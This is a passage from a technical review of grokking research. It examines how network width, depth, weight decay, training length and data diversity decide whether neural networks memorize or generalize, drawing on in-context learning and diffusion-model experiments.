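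This does not contradict the account of Varma and colleagues, which requires the generalizing circuit to be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Huang and colleagues' map omits speed. Its boundaries show where a network ends up, but the label "grokking" also implies that the network memorizes first. To predict that order as well, the map would need a third boundary at the crossover size. Song and Ye used division, dropout and small batches, and these differences between the experiments could shift the boundaries.

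Larger datasets also removed the delay in other experiments. With 4,000 and 5,000 examples, Huang and colleagues saw networks reach high training and held-out accuracy together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the addition table modulo 97 because networks trained on larger shares generalized without the delay. In Zhu and colleagues' addition runs, more data cut the time to generalize from about 3,500 steps to 500, roughly as long as memorization took.

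### Never, or not yet?

A flat held-out curve does not show that a network will never generalize. In one run by Varma and colleagues with 1,532 examples, held-out accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. They expect that with longer training, many of their partly generalized runs would have generalized fully, and many of the others at least partly.

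A better test is to take a network that already computes the rule and train it on the same small dataset. If it switches to memorizing, training favors the memorizing solution at that amount of data. If it keeps the rule, then a better solution was available to a network that failed to learn the rule from a random start, but training did not reach it in time.

In Varma and colleagues' experiments, networks that began with the rule ended at about 70% held-out accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that began from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. In a related comparison on small datasets, the networks that began with the rule always finished with lower training error, so the randomly initialized networks had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple. With between 1,000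 and 2,000 examples, a network of width 128 can apparently stay in the memorizing solution for a very long time although a better solution exists.

Huang and colleagues did not report this test at different widths. All their thresholds come from randomly initialized networks, and they do not state when training stopped, though at least one width-8 run lasted 40,000 epochs. Part of the difference between widths 32 and 64 could therefore arise because wider networks generalize faster, so more of them generalize before training ends.

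The speed laws from earlier sections give a rough idea of how much a fixed stopping time could explain. Under Kataria's fitted law, doubling the width would lower the data requirement at a fixed stopping time from 4,000 to about 3,650 examples. Song and Ye's law implies that doubling the width makes generalization about 4 times faster, which would lower the requirement to about 2,000. The observed value of 3,000 lies between the two.

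Close to the threshold, however, the time to generalize probably depends much more steeply on the amount of data. If the dependence is as steep as in Power and colleagues' permutation runs, where that time grew by 40 to 50% for each 1% of the table removed, the same two speedups would lower the data requirement by only about 60 to 500 examples. A stopping time might therefore explain anywhere from almost none to all of the effect of width.

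Time limits can also make weight decay look more decisive than it is. Kataria describes a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1 between networks that grok and those that do not, whereas Varma and colleagues found that its strength hardly affected where networks ended up. Kataria stopped training at 150,000 steps, and networks with weaker decay take longer to generalize. Even within that limit, the boundary is not absolute. Kataria tested each of four strengths in 96 configurations, and only 87 configurations in total failed to generalize, so some networks must have generalized even at the weakest setting, 0.1. Kataria's evidence on how width and weight decay interact is contradictory, so it does not show which widths a time limit would affect most.

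The movie-review experiment is especially sensitive to when training stops. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, decay alone shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step. At that rate, undoing the tenfold enlargement of the starting weights would take about 230,000 steps, the same order of magnitude as the 350,000 steps that Zhu and colleagues' network needed to generalize. They say that each result takes less than three hours on one graphics processor but give no step limit for the size comparison. If the wider networks needed more shrinking, some that seemed to have too little data may instead have been stopped too early.

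## Does adding depth have the same effect as adding width?

Most measurements of the race come from networks that differ in width. Adding layers also raises the parameter count, but it gives signals and weight corrections more layers to pass through, and they can grow or shrink at each one. Experiments suggest that extra depth is less dependable than extra width and sometimes slows both memorization and generalization. But most of these experiments changed something else along with depth, so they do not isolate its effect.

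### Two, four and eight layers

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa trained networks without attention on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. They ran five seeds at each of three depths, for up to 400,000 steps:

| | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that generalized | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Delays in those runs (thousands of steps) | 20, 26, 32, 210 | none | 24, 28, 48 |
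| Mean delay (steps) | 72,000 | none | 33,333 |
| Width | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| Residual connections, layer normalization, gradient clipping | No | No | Yes |
| Approximate parameter count | 181,000 | 313,000 | At least 2.2 million |

Residual connections add a block's input to its output, which gives signals a path around the block. Gradient clipping caps the size of each correction to the weights.

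Manir and Rupa conclude that the effect of depth is non-monotonic and that deeper networks need features like these to stabilize them. The mean delay is also shorter at eight layers than at two, but a single slow run greatly raises the depth-2 mean, and the other three runs average 26,000 steps. If an unfinished run counts as slower than any finished one, the median delay is 32,000 steps at depth 2 and 48,000 at depth 8, which reverses the order.

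The comparison between four and eight layers does not isolate depth, because the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide, had at least seven times as many parameters and had three stabilizing features that the others lacked. The comparison between two and four layers is cleaner, since only the depth and the resulting parameter count changed. But it used one learning rate and one weight decay, which suited the two-layer networks much better than the four-layer ones.

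### Why did the four-layer networks fail?

Other experiments in the same paper used four-layer networks with different settings. Some also changed the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its total input:

| Width | Learning rate | Weight decay | Activation | Runs that generalized | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | GELU | 0 of 5 | none |
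| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | ReLU | 2 of 5 | 266,000 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | Tanh | 3 of 5 | 243,000 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | GELU | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.001 | GELU | 3 of 3 | 25,300 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.002 | GELU | 0 of 3 | none |

Four-layer networks can still generalize. With a suitable weight decay, the wider ones did so about as quickly as most of the two-layer networks. The last two rows differ only in weight decay, and doubling it changed the result from complete success to complete failure.

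Manir and Rupa explain the original failure in two incompatible ways. When they discuss depth, they suggest that the networks memorized the training data and could not leave the memorizing solution in time. When they discuss activation functions, they attribute the same configuration's failure to weight decay so strong that the networks never memorized the data. The first explanation would make the failure an example of case C, while the second would mean that there was no race between memorization and generalization.

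They publish no training curves for the failed runs, but their other results favor the second explanation. They list the time to 99% training accuracy for every run at depths 2 and 8, including the three that never generalized, but list no such time for any run at depth 4. At width 512 and the same weight decay of 0.002, none of the three runs reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps.

It would also be surprising if the network were just slow to escape memorization at these settings. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the regularization strength. Scaling the delays from the two successful GELU rows predicts a delay of about 34,000 to 38,000 steps for the failed configuration, roughly a tenth of the training limit.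 This estimate is rough because those networks were wider.

The networks also had enough capacity to memorize the 1,882 training examples, which takes about 12,400 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in transformers, a network of this size could store about 20 times as much.

Extra layers may have lowered the amount of weight decay that the networks could tolerate. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, study linear networks, which have no activation function. For a pattern of strength η in the data and a network with L ≥ 3 layers, they give the weight decay above which the network cannot hold the pattern at all:

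β_c = (1/(1 − k)) × (η(1 − k)/(2 − k))^(2 − k), with k = 2/L

For η = 0.8, this limit is about 0.35 with three layers, 0.28 with four and 0.20 with eight. If a similar limit applies to networks with activation functions, a weight decay that suits two layers could be too strong for four. Residual connections might then have helped the eight-layer networks by letting signals bypass the layers. Manir and Rupa did not test either idea.

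### Deeper networks on images

In an earlier experiment, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024, *Deep Grokking*) trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, all of width 400, to recognize handwritten digits. With 5,000 training images, the deeper networks took longer to reach high accuracy on both training and test images, and the delay between the two was also longer.

With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network showed no significant grokking. In the 8- and 12-layer networks, test accuracy rose in two separate stages. Both stages came later with 12 layers than with 8, and test accuracy after the first stage was lower.

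Fan and colleagues also measured feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. It began to fall when test accuracy began to rise. In the networks trained on 5,000 images, one late layer had strongly compressed outputs at depth 4, compared with three at depth 8 and six at depth 12. Fan and colleagues suggest that compression across more layers makes grokking more pronounced, but the evidence is a correlation across three depths.

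The starting weights offer a simpler explanation. To produce grokking, Fan and colleagues multiplied PyTorch's standard starting weights by 8 in networks of every depth. In a network of this type, the standard weights shrink a signal by a factor of about 2.4 per layer, while the multiplied weights make it grow by a factor of about 3.3 per layer. The starting output of the 12-layer network would therefore be more than 10,000 times as large as that of the 4-layer one. Kumar and colleagues found that enlarging a network's output was enough to lengthen the delay, so the deeper networks might have generalized later even if depth had no other effect.

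The parameter count also tripled between 4 and 12 layers, and Fan and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used. With 2,000 images, changing the weight decay also changed the outcome for one of their networks, which failed to generalize at 0.005, grokked at 0.01 and generalized in two stages at 0.05.

### Theory allows either direction

Ersoy and Wiesner predict that deeper networks will take longer to generalize. In their account, weight decay creates a barrier between a poor solution and a better one, and the noise from training on small batches eventually pushes the network across. The time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier's height, which they expect to increase with depth.

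They tested the escape mechanism but not the effect of depth, since all their experiments used linear networks with three layers and 170 parameters. A network started in the poor solution took about 5,500 epochs to escape, while a randomly initialized one reached the better solution in about 10. The mechanism also needs noise from small batches, so it cannot explain the delays in Manir and Rupa's networks, which were trained on the whole training set at every step.

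Depth can also make generalization easier. Notsawo and colleagues studied linear problems in which only a few of the inputs matter. To generalize, a shallow model needed an explicit penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to zero; ordinary weight decay was not enough. In a deeper model, each coefficient is a product of several weights, so coefficients near zero change slowly and large ones change quickly. As a result, gradient descent tends to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients, even without a penalty. Notsawo and colleagues found that adding depth could create or remove grokking in this way, which was impossible in the shallow model.

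*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers learned to handle sentences with unfamiliar structures long after their performance on familiar ones had leveled off. On two datasets, this late generalization improved with depth up to a point and then declined. Manir and Rupa found the opposite pattern, with the worst results at the middle depth, but only the eight-layer networks in their comparison had stabilizing features.

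### Does depth speed up memorization?

Wider networks usually memorize a given dataset sooner. There is weaker evidence that deeper networks do. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained transformers on text derived from a medical knowledge graph. Embedding size, which sets the width, was the main influence on learning speed and capacity. Extra layers helped little and could hurt performance on the simpler datasets.

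Extra layers add storage, but the amount varies between studies. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, the number of facts that transformers of width 8 could memorize grew more slowly than the number of layers. A power law with an exponent of 0.65 fits the results, so doubling the layers allows about 57% more facts. Training also became less stable with depth. The share of runs that reached perfect accuracy but did not hold it for 50 steps rose from 2.9% with one layer to 10.3% with eight. The deeper networks used more of the fixed training limit, so they might memorize more with longer training.

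In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found that 12-layer transformers stored about 1 bit per parameter from random sequences and one-layer transformers about 0.5. This suggests that depth can increase storage even at a given parameter count. However, the two groups also had different layer designs, and the 12-layer models trained for 200,000 steps, while the one-layer models trained for 80,000 because they converged more quickly.

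### Comparing depths at equal parameter counts

Experimenters often widen networks as they deepen them. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026), the width is 64 times the number of layers, so increasing the number of layers by half, from four to six, multiplies the parameter count by about 3.4.

Song and Ye avoided this by matching parameter counts. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on modular division, choosing widths that gave seven target sizes from 5,000 to 500,000 parameters. They used five primes and four seeds, and tried to locate the crossover size and the onset of consistent delays for each of the 25 combinations of prime and depth.

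They located both the onset of delays and the crossover size in only two cases. Delays began about 27% below the crossover size in the two-layer case and about 43% below it in the six-layer case, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. They found no crossover in 16 combinations and could not locate the onset in 23. As in their other tests, a single small network with an unresolved outcome could keep them from locating the onset.

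Matching the parameter count may have made such outcomes more common, because it makes deep networks very narrow. At prime 113, a network with 50,000 parameters is about 36 units wide with two layers and 17 with ten. At the smallest parameter target, a ten-layer network would be about 5 units wide but would still have 115 possible outputs.

Matching parameter counts works better when all the networks can learn the task. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) compares five transformers with 100,000 parameters each, from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. When judging whether 100-node graphs were connected, all five had similar training loss and accuracy, although the shallow, wide networks ran much faster. This suggests that network shape can matter little at a fixed size, but the experiment did not measure memorization on random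 labels or test for delayed generalization.

### What would separate depth from size?

Adding layers to a network without changing its width also increases its parameter count. At a width of 256, going from two layers to eight quadruples the number of weights in the hidden layers, and keeping that number constant would require halving the width to 128. An experiment therefore needs a grid of widths and depths, so that it can compare depths both at a fixed width and at a fixed parameter count. If networks with the same parameter count had the same T_mem and T_gen regardless of shape, depth would matter only through the parameter count.

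The experiment should separately control for how easily each network trains. Every network, including the shallow ones, should use the same kind of block, with residual connections and normalization, and its outputs should have the same magnitude at initialization. The experimenter should tune the learning rate and weight decay for each shape, as *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* does when measuring capacity at each depth. Each network should also be able to fit random labels, since otherwise it has no memorization time to compare. Repeating the grid without residual connections would show how much of any depth effect comes from unstable training.

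The experiment would also need many more seeds. When none of five runs generalizes, as at depth 4 in Manir and Rupa's comparison, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. With no successes in 50 runs, that upper limit would be about 6%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses hundreds of seeds per size and varies width and depth separately. The experiment could follow its sampling method, but the paper tests whether transformers can add numbers longer than those in their training data and doesn't measure the race between memorization and generalization.

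## Is the outcome set by learning speed or by storage limits?

Networks often learn the rule instead of memorizing the data when the training set is large or varied enough. They may lack the room to store the data, or they may have the room but find the rule before they finish storing the examples. Experiments with small transformers favor the second explanation at moderate data diversity (K, the number of distinct items or tasks available to memorize). Storage probably becomes the limit only at much higher diversity.

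The two explanations predict different effects of adding parameters. If storage is the limit, a larger network can memorize more, so the diversity needed for generalization should rise roughly in proportion to capacity. If speed is the limit, extra capacity has no effect by itself. Adding parameters then raises the required diversity if memorization speeds up more than generalization, and lowers it if generalization speeds up more.

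The two explanations also differ in what they predict when model size is fixed. Slowing how fast the network learns the rule, without changing how much it can store, should affect the outcome only if speed is the limit. An account based on speed, called a kinetic model, predicts the outcome from how fast a network learns each solution rather than from which solution is best in the end. On modular division, relative speed predicted the onset of delays better than capacity alone, but the test covered only ten primes. More direct evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

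### Solving a task by memory or by lookup

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses a task with two possible solutions. The training set contains K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. The network receives 100 labeled items from this set, followed by an unlabeled copy of one of them, and has to supply the missing label.

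A network can solve this by storing the labels of all K items in its weights, which is the memorizing solution. It can also find the matching item in the input and copy its label. This lookup is the generalizing solution, because it works just as well for items the network has never seen.

Nguyen and Reddy trained a one-layer transformer in which an attention head passes information from the labeled items to a feed-forward network of width 512. The transformer memorized the labels and never learned to look them up when K was well below about 10,000, but learned lookup without memorizing when K was well above that. The change was sharp, and near the threshold some runs memorized while others learned lookup.

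Limited storage probably does not explain this threshold. Storing 10,000 two-valued labels takes 10,000 bits. The feed-forward network has at least 300,000 parameters, which could hold more than 200,000 bits at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in their transformers. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward network on its own, it memorized up to 10,000 items almost perfectly.

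### How memorization slows generalization

To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model with two separate parts. The feed-forward network receives only the target item, so all it can do is memorize. The attention head compares the target with the labeled items, so all it can do is look up. Each part produces a score, and the scores add:

probability that the label is +1 = σ(z_mem + z_gen)

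where σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. Nguyen and Reddy assumed this separation and did not derive it from the full transformer.

They reduced the attention head to two numbers. One, β, sets how strongly the head favors items that resemble the target. The other, w, sets how strongly it passes on the label it finds. Both start near zero, and early in training they change at approximately these rates:

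dw/dt ≈ (c/N) × e^β

dβ/dt ≈ (c/N) × w × e^β

Here N is the number of labeled items in the input, and c is the average probability that the memorizing part assigns to the wrong label. At the start, this part performs at chance, so c is ½. As it memorizes, c falls toward zero.

Both rates are proportional to c. Training changes the weights only while error remains, and memorization removes error, so the memorizing part slows down the lookup part even though the two share no weights. The lookup part barely slows memorization at first, because an untrained attention head contributes very little to the answer. According to the equations, lookup appears suddenly after a long wait because growth in w speeds up the growth of β, and growth in β speeds up the growth of both.

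Dividing the second equation by the first gives dβ/dw ≈ w. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, it follows that β ≈ β₀ + w²/2. Substituting this back and integrating shows that the network learns lookup at the time t when

I_K(t) ≈ N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀), where I_K(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ c(s) ds

I_K(t) is training time adjusted for memorization. While the memorizing part still performs at chance, 2c equals 1 and I_K(t) grows at the same rate as ordinary time. As memorization removes the error, I_K(t) grows more slowly. The right-hand side is the generalization time, T_gen, of a network that cannot memorize.

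If the network memorizes everything quickly, I_K(t) levels off at a final value, I_K. The network generalizes if

T_gen < I_K

and otherwise it never does. I_K is a kind of memorization time, but it measures how much error remains over the whole of training, whereas T_mem marks the moment when accuracy crosses 99%.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose T_gen is 250 steps and the error left by memorization decays exponentially, so that c = ½e^(−t/I_K):

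| I_K (steps) | Step at which the network generalizes |
|---|---|
| 200 | never |
| 260 | 850 |
| 300 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 290 |

When memorization is slow, the network generalizes only a little later than it would without memorization. The delay is long only when I_K barely exceeds T_gen, so most runs should either generalize fairly early or never.

Once learned, lookup slows memorization in turn, because it gives the right answer on almost every training input and so leaves little error to drive memorization. In the model, memorization slows by a factor of e^w but doesn't stop. If weight decay acts more strongly on the attention head than on the feed-forward network, lookup eventually fades as memorization catches up.

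### Telling the two cases apart

In the storage-limited case, the network has too little room to store all K labels, so c settles above zero. I_K(t) then grows without limit and eventually passes T_gen, however slowly the network learns lookup. In the speed-limited case, the network has enough room and c falls to zero fast enough to keep I_K finite, so generalization depends on whether T_gen is shorter than I_K.

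The division is not quite exact. If c fell in proportion to 1/t, the network would eventually memorize everything, but I_K would still be infinite. I_K can also be infinite when a few items are common and most are very rare, because the rare ones keep the error high for so long. The model therefore predicts that such uneven data favor lookup, and Nguyen and Reddy note that this agrees with earlier experiments.

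To find out which case applied to their network, they trained the feed-forward part alone on 500 to 50,000 equally common items and recorded c throughout. In this range, c fell fast enough to make I_K finite, so the network was limited by learning speed. I_K grew approximately as K^0.7, so doubling the number of items lengthened it by about 62%.

### Testing the model

At the threshold diversity, K*, the two times are equal. Since T_gen is proportional to N and I_K to K^0.7, the threshold should follow

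K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Nguyen and Reddy then measured the threshold in the original transformer for several values of N and found an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the number of labeled items in the input raised the diversity needed for generalization about 2.7 times. The prediction is impressive because the figure of 0.7 came from separate experiments without an attention head. The increase is also hard to explain by storage limits, because a longer input doesn't add labels to the training set or reduce the feed-forward network's capacity.

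Differences between training runs also suggest that learning speed sets the outcome. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to the threshold, at K = 9,666, with different random starts. Most either learned lookup fairly early or had not learned it after about 450,000 steps. A storage limit would be the same for all of them, so it would not by itself explain this split. In the kinetic model, T_gen depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences in β₀ can put a run on either side of the threshold.

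In the other test, every input contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. Normally one label is slightly more common in the input, and the target is slightly more likely to have that label, which gives a weak hint that pushes w in the right direction. The model predicts that networks without this hint will often fail to learn lookup. In the experiment, many runs did fail, and the threshold rose greatly. Balancing the labels does not change how many labels the network must store.

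Three more predictions held. The median time to learn lookup grew in proportion to N, the times had a long tail of slow runs, and the errors of the two solutions were related as expected if their scores add. These results support the model's description of lookup and its assumption of separate parts, but they do not distinguish a speed limit from a storage limit.

### What would a larger network do?

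Nguyen and Reddy report no experiments that vary the width of the feed-forward network, so any effect of size is an inference from their model. Larger networks usually memorize faster, which should make I_K shorter at any given K. The network would then need more diverse data to generalize. If a larger network halved I_K and left T_gen unchanged, the threshold would rise by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. If it halved T_gen as well, the threshold would stay the same.

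In the simplified model, widening the feed-forward network cannot affect T_gen, because lookup happens entirely in the attention head. Widening a whole transformer also enlarges the attention head, so it could shorten both the memorization time and T_gen. The model therefore predicts that the threshold rises with a larger feed-forward network, but it gives no firm prediction for a larger transformer.

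Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, provide some direct evidence. They trained transformers on three in-context tasks, one based on Nguyen and Reddy's, and compared each network's predictions with those of an ideal memorizer and an ideal generalizer. Widening the feed-forward layers made networks behave like the memorizer over a larger range of data diversities and training times. This agrees with the inference from the kinetic model.

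Wurgaft and colleagues explain the result without referring to memorization speed. They treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the two predictors:

log(odds of memorizing) = g × t^(1−α) × ΔL − P

where t is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's error on the training data is, and P is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants g and α come from fitting the model to the networks' behavior. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. If memorizing gives lower error, the first term eventually outgrows the penalty and the network switches.

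Each predictor's complexity was the compressed size of the code and data it needs, raised to a fitted power. With only three fitted constants for 11 training runs, the model closely matched the networks' predictions, explaining an average of 97% of the variance on the regression task. The fitted power fell exponentially as width increased, so wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty.

This accurately describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it, because Wurgaft and colleagues inferred the penalty from the behavior itself. A wider network might have a smaller penalty because it memorizes faster, because it has more room, or both. Measuring I_K separately at each width would help distinguish these possibilities.

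Under their formula, a network can also keep generalizing when neither learning speed nor storage limits it. When the training set contains so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers, ΔL is close to zero. The network then gains almost nothing by memorizing, so the switch to memorization could take arbitrarily long.

### Two thresholds in one network

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of both a speed limit and a storage limit in the same transformer. They trained it on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. Given part of a sequence, the transformer had to predict the next state.

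In this task, memorizing means recognizing which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalling its stored table. Generalizing means counting which states have followed the current one earlier in the same sequence, which also works for new chains. At first the network did neither. It predicted each state according to how often that state had appeared so far. What it learned next depended on K:

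| Number of chains | Course of training | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes without learning to count transitions | Memorization is faster |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts transitions first, memorizes later | Counting is faster, but memorizing gives lower error |
| Above about 7,000 | Expected to count transitions indefinitely | The network cannot store and recall the chains well enough |

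The lower threshold is unlikely to be a storage limit, based on a rough calculation. The transformer has two layers of width 64, or about 100,000 parameters. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 94 chains have 8,460. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could use about 42 bits for each probability, far more than it needs. With 7,000 chains, it would have only about 0.6 bits for each.

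Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition for influence over the output. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted average of the outputs of a memorizing circuit and a counting circuit. Training increases the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and a circuit with more weight receives larger corrections, so it improves faster. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have been better after longer training.

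Adding chains slows memorization but hardly affects how long the network takes to learn to count transitions. According to Gibson and colleagues, the counting circuit begins to form because of weak regularities in the sequences. For example, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. These regularities appear on average across randomly drawn chains, so the network can learn from them however many chains there are.

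### Changing the speeds directly

To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of each process separately. They first slowed the counting circuit, which depends on the first layer attending to the previous state. They reduced the corrections that training makes to this attention to a tenth of their normal size, without changing how the network computes its predictions. They also trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled.

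The other experiment sped up memorization by giving the second feed-forward block the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold. Checks showed that each intervention changed the speed of its intended process and had little effect on the other process.

The twofold shift is smaller, but it is the better evidence for a speed limit. The intervention that produced it left the network's architecture and capacity unchanged, so a storage limit cannot explain the shift. The other intervention gave the network extra weights for every chain and removed the need to recognize the chain, so it may have reduced the storage needed as well as the time. Both results come from only four random starts.

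The exact value of 94 also depends on the length of training, because Gibson and colleagues counted a network as generalizing if a measure of the counting circuit passed a set level within 10,000 steps. But longer training apparently does not remove the split. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some generalized early and others had not generalized after 50,000 steps.

### How network dimensions affect the second threshold

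The upper threshold is harder to measure, because a network that is still generalizing might memorize later. Gibson and colleagues timed the interval between the start of counting and the point at which training error fell below the lowest error that counting alone could achieve. The interval grew approximately as

(7,000 − K)^(−2)

which becomes infinite at K = 7,000. If we ignore an additional offset in their fit, it would be about 36 times as long at K = 6,000 as at K = 1,000.

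A second estimate comes from the share of chains that the network memorized. Beyond roughly 256 chains, it memorized only some of them, and the share kept falling as K rose. Extending this trend to zero gives a threshold of about 5,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are extrapolations. The second also suggests that storage limits begin to have an effect long before they rule out memorization.

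Gibson and colleagues calculate that an ideal memorizer with unlimited storage would still make smaller errors than counting at high K. The explanation suggested by Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, that memorizing eventually offers no advantage, therefore does not fit this case well. The network seems unable to reach the ideal memorizing solution.

To find out which part of the network sets the limit, they built a simplified version of the memorizing circuit. An encoder turns each pair of neighboring states into a list of numbers. The circuit averages these lists over the sequence to form a task vector, which identifies the chain. A decoder then combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues varied three dimensions of this circuit and looked for the number of chains at which it stopped outperforming counting:

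| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Longer task vector, up to about 100 numbers | Rises roughly exponentially |
| Second hidden layer in the encoder | Almost none |
| Second hidden layer in the decoder | Rises about tenfold or more |

Parameter count alone therefore does not determine the threshold. A second hidden layer adds parameters to either block, but it helps only in the decoder, which has to retrieve the right probabilities for each chain. The task vector also has an exponential effect, much steeper than the accompanying increase in parameters. The limit seems to depend both on how well the network can represent and recall the chains and on how many bits its weights can hold.

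These results have not been confirmed in the full transformer, where a longer task vector would usually require a wider network. They also depend on a fixed training limit of 400,000 steps. A deeper decoder may raise the threshold because it can store more, because it learns faster, or both. Measuring the threshold at several training lengths would help show which.

Gibson and colleagues argue that the two thresholds explain why some earlier studies found a race and others found a capacity limit. They also point to a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

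### When the two solutions share parts

The kinetic model of Nguyen and Reddy assumes that memorization and generalization use separate parts of the network. Experiments by Gibson and colleagues suggest that this may not always hold. When they trained their simplified memorizing circuit on very many chains, it learned to generalize if its task vector was long enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. They also prevented a full transformer from using its usual counting circuit, and it still generalized once its width was about 100. Whether one circuit can both memorize and generalize may therefore depend on the size of the network.

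*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied two solutions that share weights. The transformer had two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Each input contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

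The network first learned to find the matching image and copy its label. Later it switched to a partly memorized solution, in which it recalled the label of the third image's class and checked which of the two labels in the input matched. To see which solution dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels. After the swap, a network that copies gives the label now paired with the matching image, while one that relies on memory gives the original label.

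Both solutions used the same attention heads in the second layer. When Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layer with the final version, the networks behaved almost as before, except those from very early in training. The switch from copying to memory happened in the first layer. Freezing that layer at any point stopped further changes in behavior.

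Learning the memorized solution also helped the network learn to copy. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from one input to the next, so that the network could succeed only by copying, it made little progress. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original task. A second layer from a network trained only to use memory helped too, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. A network that had fully learned the memorized solution did not begin copying when they moved it to the original task.

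In the model of Nguyen and Reddy, memorization can only slow generalization. These results show that it can also help, if it builds a part that both solutions need. Faster memorization could then help generalization by building the shared part sooner, and hurt it by leaving less time to learn copying before the network comes to rely on memory. A larger network might therefore generalize more or less readily, depending on which effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues did not vary width to test this.

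The results do not refute the kinetic model for the task it was built to explain. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer has a feed-forward network that can memorize while the attention head looks up labels, and the measured errors are consistent with the assumption that the scores from these two components add. Singh and colleagues' main network has only attention layers, so both solutions must use them. Its memorized solution is also unusual because it works only if the correct label appears in the input.

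Singh and colleagues summarized the interaction in a small mathematical model. Copying requires the parts a, b and c, while memory requires d, b and c, so they share b and c. The model learns d more slowly because d consists of 160 numbers, compared with 20 for each of the others. A penalty discourages it from keeping both a and d. The quantity that training reduces is

(E_copy + μ) × E_mem + α × ‖a‖² × ‖d‖²

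where E_copy and E_mem are the errors of the two solutions, α sets the strength of the penalty and μ gives memory a lasting advantage. With μ = 0.1, the model learned to copy first and later switched to memory. With μ = 0, it kept copying.

This suggested a way to make generalization last. In the original task, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made copying harder. When Singh and colleagues used the identical image instead, the network learned to copy and showed no sign of switching to memory. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward blocks. The change didn't affect the network's size or the number of labels to memorize, so copying probably lasted because it had become accurate enough that memorizing the labels offered no advantage.

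## What does size do when generalization comes first and memorization later?

Diffusion models usually reverse the order seen in grokking. They first learn to produce new, realistic images, and much later begin to reproduce their training images. In an experiment on photographs of faces, widening the network shortened the time to each stage by the same factor, so width did not affect which stage came first. This result comes from only three sizes. It differs from modular arithmetic, where extra width speeds up memorization more than generalization.

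### Why diffusion models generalize first

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to images and have a network predict the noise. The trained network can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. In effect, it has learned the score, a function that gives the direction from any noisy image toward more likely ones.

A diffusion model's training error is lowest when its score leads every noisy image to one of the n training images, so a network that minimized this error perfectly could produce only copies. In grokking, weight decay eventually favors the general rule over memorization. When a diffusion model is trained without such a penalty, nothing in its training favors new images in the long run, so it generalizes only as long as it falls short of the best fit.

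A network can fall short of the best-fitting score for a long time because that score is hard to learn. When little noise remains, the best-fitting score points toward the nearest training image and changes abruptly halfway between two of them. The score for faces in general is much smoother. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, so early in training they approximate the general score.

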